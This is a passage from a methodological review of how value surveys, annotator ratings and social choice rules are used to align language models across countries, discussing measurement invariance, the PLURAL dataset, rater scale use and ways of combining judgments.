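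The scores varied widely within each country, but the distributions looked much the same in all five. The Inglehart–Welzel dimensions didn't explain differences between countries here. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because everyday prompts are not political. The dimensions also come from country averages and have failed invariance tests, so there was little reason to expect them to work the same way for individual choices in a new setting. The researchers also acknowledge that people may have chosen a response for its tone or usefulness.

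Chance accounts for some of the variation within countries. Each person saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each if evenly divided. The main analysis left out every choice of the default response, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%. That leaves roughly three choices per dimension for a typical American. If Americans had picked at random among the other three responses, their scores would still have varied around "balanced", with a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing each person's scores on two halves of the prompts would show how much of the variation reflects lasting preferences.

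The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used GPT-4o to classify the values in their responses. In English, nearly all the models gave mostly secular-rational and self-expression responses, and their scores matched those of only 41% of people. This figure probably exaggerates the gap between models and people. Each model's score is an average over all the relevant prompts, while a person's is an average over a few choices, so people's scores vary more by chance and many fall outside the models' narrow range.

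Other evidence for the gap doesn't depend on people's scores. The researchers sampled sets of four responses from a model. Only 15% of the sets contained a traditional response when sampled in the usual way, compared with 60% when the model was asked for four responses that "represent diverse values". They then trained models to favour particular values, using GPT-4o in place of human annotators. Training on the usual responses barely changed the models, even when the responses came from PRISM's 21 different models. After training on the more diverse sets, the models expressed the intended value more strongly than the original models did in about 70 to 90% of comparisons.

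Community Alignment produces its options this way. Its 3,603 annotators, separate from the survey's 15,000 respondents, made 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and annotators explained 44% of the choices in their own words. Where annotators from different countries judged the same set of responses, researchers can look for ones that work differently between countries. The explanations can then help them find out why, much as Meitinger used follow-up questions to learn what Mexicans meant by social security.

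### From a survey answer to a synthetic preference

Recruiting annotators all over the world is expensive, but the World Values Survey and the European Values Study have already asked people in 92 countries about their values. Agarwal and colleagues use the two surveys' joint data from 2017 to 2022, which cover 156,658 people. They turn the answers into preference data in four steps:

1. They keep questions about how people ought to act or what is worth pursuing, such as which qualities children should learn. They drop questions about how the world is, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal practices, such as attending religious services. Of 59 groups of questions, 41 remain.
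2. They draw 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching the country's mix of sex, age and education.
3. For each person and group of questions, they give a language model the person's demographic details and answers. The model writes five prompts that this person might send to a chatbot, each with one response that fits the answers and one that goes against them.
4. A language model expands both responses into full advice.

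In one example, based on a survey respondent who is a Brazilian woman in her fifties, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions. The preferred response advises against striking because the worker could be fired, and recommends reporting the hazards through official channels. The rejected response argues that staying in an unsafe workplace is the greater risk and that management can't fire everyone.

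The example probably comes from a question about whether people have joined an unofficial strike, might join one or never would. Someone who answers "never" may disapprove of strikes, fear being fired or live where the police break up strikes. The answer doesn't show which reason applies, so the language model has to invent one, and a chatbot trained on the pair learns the invented reason along with the answer. Schwartz raised the same objection to Inglehart's materialism questions.

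In PLURAL, Agarwal and colleagues use single answers instead of scale scores. They never add up answers about divorce, obedience and free speech, as the emancipative values index does, so that index's failed invariance test is one problem that doesn't affect PLURAL.

But a single item can still be biased, and the bias is harder to detect without other items to compare. Answers to a mistranslated question go straight into the training data. The researchers acknowledge that when respondents say men should have more right to a job than women, the pipeline produces arguments for that view. That question resembles the item about scarce jobs that Sokolov had to drop in some cultural zones.

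The conversion also discards how strongly people feel. The language model is instructed to take sides and argue forcefully, so a person who agrees slightly and one who agrees completely can end up with similar pairs. This reduces the effect of a habit of choosing extreme answers, but it can magnify a habit of agreeing. If someone leans slightly against a statement but politely agrees with it in the interview, their answer is used to generate strong arguments for it.

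Another assumption is that people who give a certain survey answer would want a chatbot's advice to match it. A devout user might want religious consolation after a death but purely practical advice about her mortgage, and someone who values obedience in children may still want a chatbot to present both sides. Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly how general attitudes relate to preferences for particular responses, and they found in their own survey that a dimension separating countries in one setting may not do so in another. The direct test would be to have the same people answer the survey questions and choose between chatbot responses.

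### What PLURAL's evaluation shows

Agarwal and colleagues first checked whether the generated data preserved the differences between countries. They took 500 people from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe and trained a simple classifier to predict each person's country. It was right 89.4% of the time from the survey answers and 78.0% from the generated responses, compared with 20% for guessing.

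These results are compatible with Fischer and Schwartz's finding that country explains little of the variation in any one value, because the classifier used the answers to all 41 groups of questions and small differences add up. But it can use any consistent difference between countries, including one caused by a bad translation. If the Japanese version of a question raised everyone's answers by a point, Japanese respondents would be easier to recognise and the accuracy would probably go up. The test therefore shows that information about people's countries remains after the conversion, but not how much of it concerns their values.

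The language model was also given each respondent's country and could add details it associated with that country. To reduce this problem, the researchers subtracted a numerical representation of each rejected response from that of the preferred one. This cancels details that appear in both responses, but not those that appear in only one.

They then used the data to train a separate version of a small Llama model for each of the five countries, and compared the results with GLOBE, a 2004 study that scored 62 societies on nine cultural dimensions based on answers from more than 17,300 middle managers. The trained models gave advice on 900 dilemmas, such as whether to pay bonuses equally or by merit, and GPT-5 Mini scored the advice from 1 to 7 on the relevant dimension. For India, training reduced the average gap between the model's scores and the country's GLOBE scores from 1.304 to 0.943,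 or by 27.7%. Japan had the smallest reduction, 15.7%.

Using a different survey for the evaluation is a good idea, because a model can't succeed just by repeating the answers it was trained on. But the comparison assumes that a 5 from an AI judge rating a piece of advice means the same as an average of 5 in managers' survey answers. That would require equal loadings and intercepts across two very different instruments. The GLOBE scores must also be comparable between countries. When the researchers gave the untrained model a country's GLOBE scores, its advice often scored no closer to them. The model may have been unable to use the numbers, or the two scales may not match.

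Most of the improvement also seems to be shared by all five countries. Their GLOBE profiles differ from each other by 0.494 on average, but the five trained models differ by only 0.089. If another country's model differs from India's by about 0.089, its error for India can be at most about 1.03. A model trained on another country's data would therefore keep roughly three-quarters of the improvement for India. Agarwal and colleagues call this compression of cultural diversity and attribute it more to the training method than to the data. A different method preserved up to 30% of the differences between countries instead of 18%.

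The survey answers still seem to help. The researchers also generated data from descriptions of imaginary people connected to India, without any survey answers. Training on 5,000 of these examples reduced the error by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for the same number of examples based on survey answers.

The result depends on the AI judge too. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, asked several models to rate how strongly texts supported or opposed each Schwartz value. For 48% of the texts, the models disagreed about whether the score should be positive or negative. Ranking the texts against each other instead reduced this to 29%. Agarwal and colleagues' judge used a detailed scoring guide and agreed closely with two stronger models. That makes the scores more repeatable, but the models could all misunderstand a culture in the same way.

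Finally, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged which of two responses was more typical of values commonly held in their country, without knowing which model had produced each one. Among the 104 who compared the model trained on PLURAL with the original, the estimated chance of choosing the trained model was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result was not statistically significant. The other 72 compared the PLURAL model with one trained on Community Alignment, and the preference for the PLURAL model was 62% in India and 52% in Brazil.

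These comparisons are within a country, so they don't require people in India and Japan to use a scale in the same way. But they measure what people think is typical, which may be a stereotype. The researchers also chose the 36 prompts on which the models' automated scores differed most, so the results provide little evidence of how often people would notice a difference in ordinary use. Of the 68 Indian evaluators, 52 were under 30 and 53 were men, which limits how well they represent the country.

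### Comparing models with survey respondents

Some researchers use value surveys to test models rather than train them. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) treat the joint World Values Survey data as the "ground truth" about a population. They asked older OpenAI and Google models, in four languages, to imagine the opinions of randomly chosen people on topics such as abortion. They then ranked the topics by the share of imagined people in favour and compared this order with the real population's. They mention in passing that answers may not be comparable across countries. If a translation words a topic more mildly and so moves it up the population's order, a model that represents the population correctly gets a lower score.

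Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used the eleventh round of the European Social Survey, with 50,116 respondents from 29 European countries and Israel. They put 47 of its questions about values and opinions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, 20 times each and always in English. They took each model's most common answer and excluded eight questions that not every model answered. For each remaining question, they compared a person with a model like this:

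alignment = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

A person's alignment score with a model is the average over all questions. People who were richer, more educated or less religious tended to score higher. Swedes had the highest average score and Bulgarians the lowest, about 0.09 apart. Reweighting the samples so that every country had a similar mix of age, education, religion and other characteristics hardly changed the differences between countries.

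The formula uses raw answers, so any bias in an item affects the score. Suppose a country's answering habits move everyone's answers half a point farther from the model's on six-point questions. Their alignment score would fall by 0.5/6, or about 0.08, almost the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria. In practice, the shift would move answers closer to the model's on some questions and farther on others, so the effect would usually be smaller.

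Wightman and colleagues cite the study by Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz as evidence that the Schwartz questions are comparable enough across Europe. However, that study found equal loadings but not equal intercepts, and average alignment scores depend on both.

The formula also favours moderate answers. On a scale from 0 to 10, a model that answers 5 can't score below 1 − 5/11, or 0.55, with anyone. A model that answers 9 scores 0.18 with a person who answers 0. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which often chose the middle of the scale, had the two highest overall scores, 0.745 and 0.708. Wightman and colleagues checked whether people's tendency to give extreme answers could explain their results, and concluded that it didn't explain the main patterns but could contribute to them, especially for these two models.

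Country alone explained from 7.3% (Mistral Large) to 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in people's alignment scores. Only the models' answers differed, because the respondents and their answers were the same. The percentages therefore describe how people's distance from a particular model's answers varies between countries, not how much a person's country shapes her values. For a model that always answers in the middle of the scale, that distance is how extreme a person's answers are.

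How much country explains also depends on the questions asked. For most of the models, country explained much less of the variation on the 21 Schwartz portraits than on the full set, which includes questions about gay rights, climate change and the European Union. This fits the earlier evidence that nationality predicts some concrete attitudes better than it predicts broad values. Adapting a chatbot to each country would therefore help a developer less if the goal is to reflect Schwartz's values than if it is to reflect political opinions.

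### Sorting the same statements

A test can also compare how people and models order their priorities. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a procedure called a Q-sort, in which 35 people sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority. Each column had a fixed number of places, with eight in each outermost column and 28 in the middle one. Because everyone fills the same places, a habit of agreeing or choosing extremes can't affect the result. But like centring, the procedure also removes any real difference in how much people care about the statements overall.

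The researchers asked 12 models to rank the same statements and assigned the ranks to the same columns. Each model ranked the statements ten times at each of two levels of output randomness, which gave 240 sorts in all.

Among the people, the researchers found three shared viewpoints: empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. They used these to map how the statements relate to each other, and compared this map with one for each model. After rotation, GPT-5.1's map matched best, with a correlation of .372, and several other correlations were close to zero. Two models produced exactly the same order every time, so the researchers couldn't draw maps for them.

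The human and model maps come from different kinds of variation, so the weak match between them doesn't show that models organise values differently from people. The human map is based on differences between 35 people, while a model's map is based on differences between repeated runs of that one model, which are mostly random. A better comparison would treat many different models as the respondents.

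Zheng and colleagues also compared each model's average ranking with the three human viewpoints, which avoids this problem. The highest correlation was only .332, and the median was .143. But rankings can depend heavily on how the request is worded. When the researchers reworded it for GPT-5.1, the model's average rankings under different wordings correlated at only .099 at one randomness setting and .302 at the other. If a model's ranking changes this much with the wording, its disagreement with people reveals little about its priorities.

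### Can one questionnaire measure a person and a model?

To compare people and models on the same scale, researchers need scalar invariance between them, just as they do between two countries. For example, a survey portrait might describe someone who enjoys life's pleasures. A person who says the portrait isn't like them probably cares less about pleasure than most people do. A model may give the same answer because its developers trained it not to claim feelings. Its answer would then reflect how it describes itself, not how much weight it gives to pleasure when advising someone about a holiday.

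Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found evidence of such a tendency. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires designed for people, on subjects such as personality, values and wellbeing. They summarised each questionnaire by one score, based on the main way in which the models' answers differed. A single component explained 47.1% of the variation across these scores. It correlated more strongly than .50, positively or negatively, with 32 of the 45 scores, although the questionnaires were meant to measure quite different things.

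The component seems to be partly about claiming an inner life. When the models were asked to answer as a typical human would, they disagreed much less on some items, and a score based on those items correlated at .864 with the component. Human raters who didn't know the hypothesis also judged 289 items on six properties. Models high on the component tended to agree more with items about feelings and experiences and less with socially desirable ones. Together, the six properties explained 22.1% of the differences in how strongly items were related to the component, so most of its meaning is still unclear.

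The 47.1% figure covers the 45 summary scores, not all the answers. Using one score per questionnaire also leaves out other differences between the models and makes a common tendency look more dominant. The researchers didn't fit the same statistical model to people and AI systems, so this isn't a formal invariance test. But if a general tendency affects so many questionnaires, we can't assume that an AI model's score on any one of them measures what it measures in people. Models from the same company can also score very differently on the component. GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of all, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.42.

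A formal invariance test would need at least 400 models, Luong's minimum for a group, that are different enough to count as separate respondents. These would be hard to find because many models share training data or derive from the same base model. Running one model 400 times wouldn't help, as the Q-sort study illustrates. If all models avoided claiming feelings to the same degree, their answers on every item about pleasure would be lower by a similar amount, and an invariance test can't detect that.

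Researchers therefore also need to check whether a model's questionnaire scores predict what it does. If a model scores high on security, it should recommend the safer option more often than other models do when users ask about jobs, investments or travel. If it passed this test across many topics and wordings, researchers would have a reason to interpret its score, even without a formal invariance test. But the score wouldn't be comparable with a person's. A person's security score concerns what guides her own life, while a model's advice concerns someone else's, and a cautious person may well encourage a friend to take a risk.

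For many purposes, developers don't need a common scale. They can show people a model's responses and ask which ones they prefer, as Zhang and colleagues did. Then only people answer questions about values, and nobody has to decide what it means for a portrait to be "like" a model. Developers still face the problem of comparing judgments from people in different countries.

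## Do ratings from annotators in different countries mean the same thing?

Suppose two annotators rate how harmful a joke about religion is on a scale from 0 to 4, and one gives it a 3 and the other a 1. They may hold different values, so one sees mockery of religion as a serious harm and the other doesn't. They may understand the criterion differently, with one counting hurt feelings as harm and the other counting only danger to people's safety. Or they may agree about the joke and about the word "harmful" but use the scale differently, because the second annotator saves high numbers for the worst cases.

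When annotators differ in their values, the difference is information about what people want and should stay in the data. When they interpret the criterion differently, the developer needs to ask a clearer question, and when they use the scale differently, the developer needs to adjust the numbers. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives "helpful" as an example of an unclear criterion. One annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Giving each of them a personalised chatbot would be a mistake if they all want the same replies and differ only in what they call helpful.

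Even annotators who share a language can apply different criteria. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic speakers rated the cultural appropriateness of language models' responses from 1 to 5. In each of the 50 most contested cases, at least one annotator gave the lowest rating and another gave the highest. These annotators applied different and often incompatible criteria. Nearly all of them gave coherent written reasons, so carelessness rarely explained the disagreement.

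People from different cultures also use rating scales differently. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) cites research in which people who endorsed individualism chose the midpoint of a scale less often, even on questions unrelated to culture. It also cites a study in which annotators from the United States, Britain, Australia, Singapore and South Africa disagreed significantly about what counts as hate speech. That disagreement could come from any of the three sources.

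### When only the scale differs

Suppose all annotators find two posts equally harmful and understand "harmful" the same way, but those in group A give such posts a 3 and those in group B give them a 2. If 80% of the first post's raters are from A, its average is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8. If 80% of the second post's raters are from B, its average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2. A platform that removes posts with an average above 2.5 will remove only the first.

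This can easily happen when people rate posts in their own language, because each language then has its own mix of annotators. A reward model trained on these ratings could learn that whatever distinguishes the first post, such as its language or topic, makes it more harmful. Hiring more annotators in the same proportions wouldn't help.

If both posts had the same mix of annotators, they would get the same average. But the effect of the cut-off would still depend on that mix. The platform would remove every post of this kind if all the annotators came from A, and keep them all if the annotators all came from B.

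The ratings would look the same if people in A really thought such posts were worse. In that case, subtracting the difference between the groups would erase a real disagreement. Researchers need more than the averages to choose the right correction.

### Comparing ratings with a reference

In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) try to separate how people use a scale from how they respond to severity. They assume that every item has an unobservable true severity, which each person perceives differently. They compare a group's scores from 0 to 4 with a reference that labels each item safe or unsafe. The reference comes either from trained annotators who follow written guidelines or from all the ordinary annotators outside the group.

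One of their measures, monotonic precision area, shows whether a higher score reliably means a more severe item. For each score, the researchers calculate what share of the items that received it are unsafe according to the reference. Suppose these shares are 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% for the scores 0 to 4. Each step up the scale then carries information. In another group, the shares might be 10%, 40%, 40%, 40% and 80%, so that a 1, a 2 and a 3 all mean the same thing. The formula is

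total = Σ [p(s) − highest share at any score up to i]

where p(s) is the share for score s, and the sum runs over every score s and every lower score i. Dividing by the largest possible total, which is 6 on this scale, gives 0.60 for the first group and 0.47 for the second.

The other measure, weighted recall area, is the chance that a group gives a randomly chosen unsafe item a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. It shows whether the group can tell the two kinds apart, even if its scores don't capture finer differences.

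The shares can also reveal a simple shift in scale use. If 60% of the items that A rates 3 are unsafe, and so are 60% of the items that B rates 2, then A's 3 corresponds to B's 2. This assumes that both groups rated the same items and that the reference is equally right for both. But the measures don't completely separate scale use from sensitivity. Someone who gives every safe item a 0 and every unsafe item a 4 makes no mistakes, but can't reach the maximum monotonic precision area, because the formula also rewards using more of the scale's points.

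Mishra and colleagues applied the measures to ratings of AI-generated images and of online comments. They defined groups by combining three characteristics, such as ethnicity, age and gender.

| Items | Reference | Main differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images | Trained annotators | Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision area, but told safe from unsafe about as well as the others |
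| AI-generated images | Other ordinary annotators | Black groups were lowest on both measures |
| Online comments | Other ordinary annotators | Groups for whom religion is important, and LGBTQ+ groups, had lower monotonic precision area; groups aged 18 to 24 did best overall |

The results for the images depend on which reference is used. Black annotators' scores matched the crowd's judgment worst, but at least one other group's scores matched the trained annotators' judgment less well. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd may not perceive severity as historically marginalised groups do, while the guidelines may cover those groups' concerns. A low result therefore means that a group's scores don't track the reference, and the cause could be the group's values, its understanding of harm or its use of the scale.

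The researchers warn against using the measures to exclude groups, but they recommend selecting the most responsive annotators from every group, which carries a similar risk. If the reference comes from guidelines, this would favour the members of each group who see harm as the people who wrote the guidelines do. The results are also not direct evidence about countries, because none of the groups was defined by nationality.

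### Do annotators agree with themselves?

Some ratings may not express a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that many people answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguished four kinds of annotator response and looked for them in PRISM's ratings of chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which an annotator rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

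| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example of one annotator's ratings | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real opinion | A standard greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task or a faulty question | A response that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
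| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

The 57% share of non-attitudes applies only to ratings the researchers had already selected for being inconsistent, not to PRISM as a whole. In a wider set of 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges, 20% had ratings that differed by 15 points or more. Classifying a rating as a non-attitude also involves judgment. The greeting's score, for instance, may have depended on which other responses the annotator was comparing it with.

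The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 people in the United States to rate, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for a chatbot to give a helpful answer to each of 150 prompts. The researchers chose many borderline cases. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked at seven pairs of similar prompts. On the three pairs they considered equivalent in meaning, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

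In the most extreme case, one annotator gave 100 to one request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this to the wording. But one prompt mentioned ignoring alarms, while the other mentioned maximising power output. Someone who knows little about reactors could have a stable view about sabotage but reasonably mistake the second prompt for an engineering question.

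The less consistent half of the annotators was also more lenient, giving ratings about 13 points lower on average than the other half. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority's judgment of whether a prompt was harmful flipped for about 28 of the 150 prompts (18.6%).

This shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the filtered labels are better. Someone who rates nearly everything above 90 has much less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale. The filter may therefore remove people with lenient views as well as people with no views. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering improves a reward model.

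Li and colleagues also had the annotators fill in questionnaires on subjects such as Schwartz's values, moral foundations and empathy. Their answers, together with demographic characteristics, explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings. Differences between the prompts explained much more. A person's own ratings were more informative. When GPT-4.1 was given some of an individual's ratings, its predictions of the others were off by 19 points on average, compared with 26 points when it was given none. It may have learned what the person considered harmful, how they used the scale, or both.

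Consistency checks cannot detect when annotators interpret a criterion differently, as long as each annotator applies it consistently. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same answer next week, and so will one who always takes it to mean "supportive". Both will pass, although their ratings measure different things. If the two interpretations are common in different countries, the dataset will seem to show a difference in national preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues point this out and recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups.

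### Finding questions and annotators that work differently

One such comparison looks for differential item functioning, which occurs when people from two groups tend to answer a question differently even though they have the same amount of what it measures. An unequal intercept is one example. In *Examining the Differential Item Functioning of the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale*, Baranik, Meade and colleagues compared Americans' answers to a self-esteem questionnaire with those of people in seven other countries, and found differential item functioning in every comparison.

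In annotation, the latent variable is a property of the post or response, and the annotators are part of the measuring instrument, so researchers match posts instead of people. Suppose annotators answer several questions about each post, such as whether it insults, humiliates or threatens someone. If, among posts with the same overall score, 50% of annotators in country A but only 20% in country B say that the post humiliates its target, that question probably works differently in the two countries. Researchers can interview annotators to find out why.

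Rasch models, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, can estimate how strict each annotator is. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) applied one to social media comments. The version described by Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, is

log(probability of score k / probability of score k − 1) = hatefulness − difficulty − threshold − step

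Each comment has a level of hatefulness, and each question has a difficulty. For example, a comment has to be worse for people to say that it calls for genocide than to say that it is disrespectful. Each annotator has a threshold, which is higher for those who are less inclined to see comments as hateful. The step is how hard it is to move from one answer option to the next.

Suppose a comment has a hatefulness of 1, the difficulty and step are both zero, and two annotators have thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5. The right-hand side is then 1.5 for the first annotator and 0.5 for the second. Between two neighbouring scores, the first will pick the higher one 82% of the time and the second 62%. The model accounts for these differences when it estimates how hateful the comment is.

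Researchers can estimate thresholds only if annotators rated some of the same comments or are linked by other annotators whose comments overlap with theirs. If annotators in two countries rated entirely separate comments, higher ratings from one country could mean stricter annotators or worse comments. The hate speech dataset has 50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators, who answered ten questions about each comment they rated. To link the annotators, the researchers used 70 comments that had each received more than 200 annotations. The estimated thresholds had a reliability of 94%, so chance explained little of the difference between annotators.

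In the example with two posts, a few posts rated in both countries would show that A's ratings are a point higher than B's. Adjusting for this would give both posts the same score. But if people in A really find all such posts more harmful, the adjustment would remove a real difference in opinion as if it were only a lower threshold for giving high ratings. Centring has the same drawback in value surveys.

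A single threshold also can't capture someone who is strict about insults to religion and relaxed about insults to politicians, but researchers can let the threshold vary by topic. Sachdeva and Boudol did this for nine language models, which they placed on the scale that human annotators had established. All nine flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general thresholds would predict. The same method could show whether annotators in one country have a different threshold for, say, comments about caste than for comments in general, but not whether the difference came from their values or from how they understood the question.

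Mishra and colleagues object that models like this put everyone's perceptions on one scale and treat whatever doesn't fit as error. Sachdeva and Boudol instead see a poor fit as information about the questions, the annotators or the concept itself. Their view answers much of the objection if researchers examine the poor fit, but not if they simply use the adjusted scores.

High agreement doesn't show that a scale works either. The nine models agreed closely about whether comments called for violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .758 (1 is perfect agreement), but the question's five answer options didn't form an ordered scale, because some higher options were easier to reach than the ones below them. Annotation projects that report only agreement would miss this problem.

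### Anchors, vignettes and pairwise comparisons

Researchers can also try to prevent annotators from using the scale differently when they collect the ratings. Li and colleagues gave annotators a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and a request for help with child trafficking as an example of 100. This seems to have worked at the ends of the scale, where other plainly harmless prompts averaged about 7 and plainly harmful ones about 92. But two people who accept both examples can still rate the same borderline prompt differently, one at 40 and the other at 60. An example for the middle of the scale would help, but researchers would have to decide how harmful a borderline case is, which is what they wanted to learn from the annotators.

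If everyone rates some of the same items, called anchor items, researchers can later estimate differences between the groups and adjust for them. Each anchor item has to seem as harmful, or as helpful, to one group as to the other. If an anchor item is a joke about the royal family that people in one country find much more offensive than people in the other do, the adjustment will carry that disagreement over to the ratings of every other item.

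Vignettes are short descriptions that annotators rate so that researchers can correct for differences in how they use the scale. Suppose annotators in country A rate a mild insult to a stranger 3 for harm, and those in country B rate it 2. If annotators in A then rate a real post 3 and those in B rate it 2, both groups consider the post about as harmful as the insult. This corrects for scale use if both groups understand the vignette in the same way and each rates real posts by the standard it used for the vignette. It doesn't show whether the two groups have the same idea of harm.

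Written explanations can help make annotators' ratings comparable. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) describes a method in which GPT-4 reads an annotator's rating and explanation and converts them into a score from 0 to 100 using a fixed set of criteria. On answers to questions about documents, the new scores aligned well with the scores experts produced from the same material. Rescaling didn't make the annotators' scores correlate more strongly with one another, which is reasonable if the method preserves their real disagreements. In a study of several countries, though, the result would also depend on how well GPT-4 understood explanations from each culture.

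Pairwise comparisons avoid the rating scale. An annotator only has to say which of two responses is more helpful, so it doesn't matter whether she would have rated them 4 and 3 or 3 and 2. But if one response is more informative and the other more supportive, her choice will still depend on what she understands "helpful" to mean, just as a rating would.

Asking annotators to compare two responses may also measure something slightly different from asking them to rate each one. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, both rate and compare the same 720 pairs of responses. Annotators agreed with each other about equally well in both formats. But the preference implied by an annotator's two ratings exactly matched their directly stated preference in only 60% of cases. In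 some mismatches, the annotator saw no difference in one format and a small difference in the other. Reversals were rarer, at about 12%.

An annotator's choice between two responses also doesn't show whether both are acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority.

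That figure is less striking given that participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have met the same standard. The high acceptance rate still matters, because two people who choose different responses may each be content with the other's choice, and a dataset of forced choices would record them as disagreeing.

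### Has anyone run the full test?

No published study appears to have tested configural, metric and scalar invariance on people's ratings of AI responses across countries. The closest, *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021), tested ratings of hate speech across age groups and personality types. Its 170 annotators judged a hateful post and a neutral one on statements such as "This post encourages violence". The final model had 13 statements and five dimensions.

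Sang and Stanton tested whether hate speech ratings are invariant between people aged 18 to 33 and older people. The model passed the tests for equal loadings and equal intercepts, and failed only when they also required the errors to have the same spread. They conclude that the ratings aren't invariant and that age substantially influences how people judge hate speech. But equal loadings and intercepts (scalar invariance) are enough for comparing averages, so the failed test doesn't show that the two groups' ratings mean different things. The passed tests are only weak evidence that the ratings mean the same thing, because the older group had only 27 people, far fewer than the 400 that Luong suggests.

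Researchers have run the test on questionnaires about attitudes to AI and robots, comparing countries or languages. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) tested questions about support for military AI in nine countries and found metric invariance. When the researchers treated support as a single attitude, the CFI fell by .015 and scalar invariance failed. When they separated lethal from non-lethal uses, the CFI fell by .009, just within Chen's limit. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) found metric but not scalar invariance across English, German and Italian versions of a questionnaire. Value surveys often show the same pattern, but ratings of chatbot responses may not.

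Existing preference datasets aren't suited to the test. PRISM's annotators judged different prompts, and Community Alignment records which response each person preferred, not answers to several questions about each response. A full test would need several hundred people in each country to rate the same responses on questions such as whether they are accurate, easy to act on and considerate. If people in Brazil counted considerate responses as helpful but people in Germany didn't, the loadings would differ, and developers would know to ask about consideration separately.

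## Which ways of combining people's judgments survive partial comparability?

A developer has to decide which replies to train a chatbot to give even if she can't show that ratings from two countries mean the same thing. Social choice theory, the study of how groups can reach decisions from their members' preferences or interests, describes what she has to assume about people to combine their judgments in a given way.

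### One example and four rules

Suppose users rate two replies, P and Q, from 0 to 10. Group 1, with 60% of the users, gives P a 5 and Q a 4. Group 2, with the other 40%, gives P a 1 and Q a 3. The average is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 for P and 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6 for Q, so Q wins.

Now suppose that people in group 2 spread their ratings twice as widely as people in group 1 who feel equally strongly. Halving group 2's scores, to 0.5 for P and 1.5 for Q, corrects for this. The averages become 3.2 for P and 3.0 for Q, so P wins.

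If group 2 instead rates everything 4 points too low, its corrected scores are 5 for P and 7 for Q. The correction raises both averages by the same amount, to 5.0 and 5.2, so Q still leads by 0.2. But a developer who wants to do the best she can for the worst-off group looks only at the lowest score for each reply. The correction changes those scores from 1 for P and 3 for Q to 5 for P and 4 for Q, so her choice switches from Q to P.

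The table adds two more rules. Majority rule counts how many people prefer each reply. The head-count rule picks the reply that the fewest people find unacceptable, which here means scoring it below 2.

| Rule | What must be comparable between people | Original scores | Group 2 halved | Group 2 raised by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Units (how much one point means) | Q | P | Q |
| Best for the worst-off group | Levels (what a given score means) | Q | Q | P |
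| Fewest unacceptable scores | The line between acceptable and unacceptable | Q | Tie | Tie |
| Majority | Nothing | P | P | P |

### Arrow's theorem and the ways around it

Majority rule can fail to pick a winner when there are three or more options. Suppose a third of users rank three replies P, Q, R, another third rank them Q, R, P, and the rest rank them R, P, Q. Then two-thirds prefer P to Q, two-thirds prefer Q to R, and two-thirds prefer R to P, so every reply loses to another.

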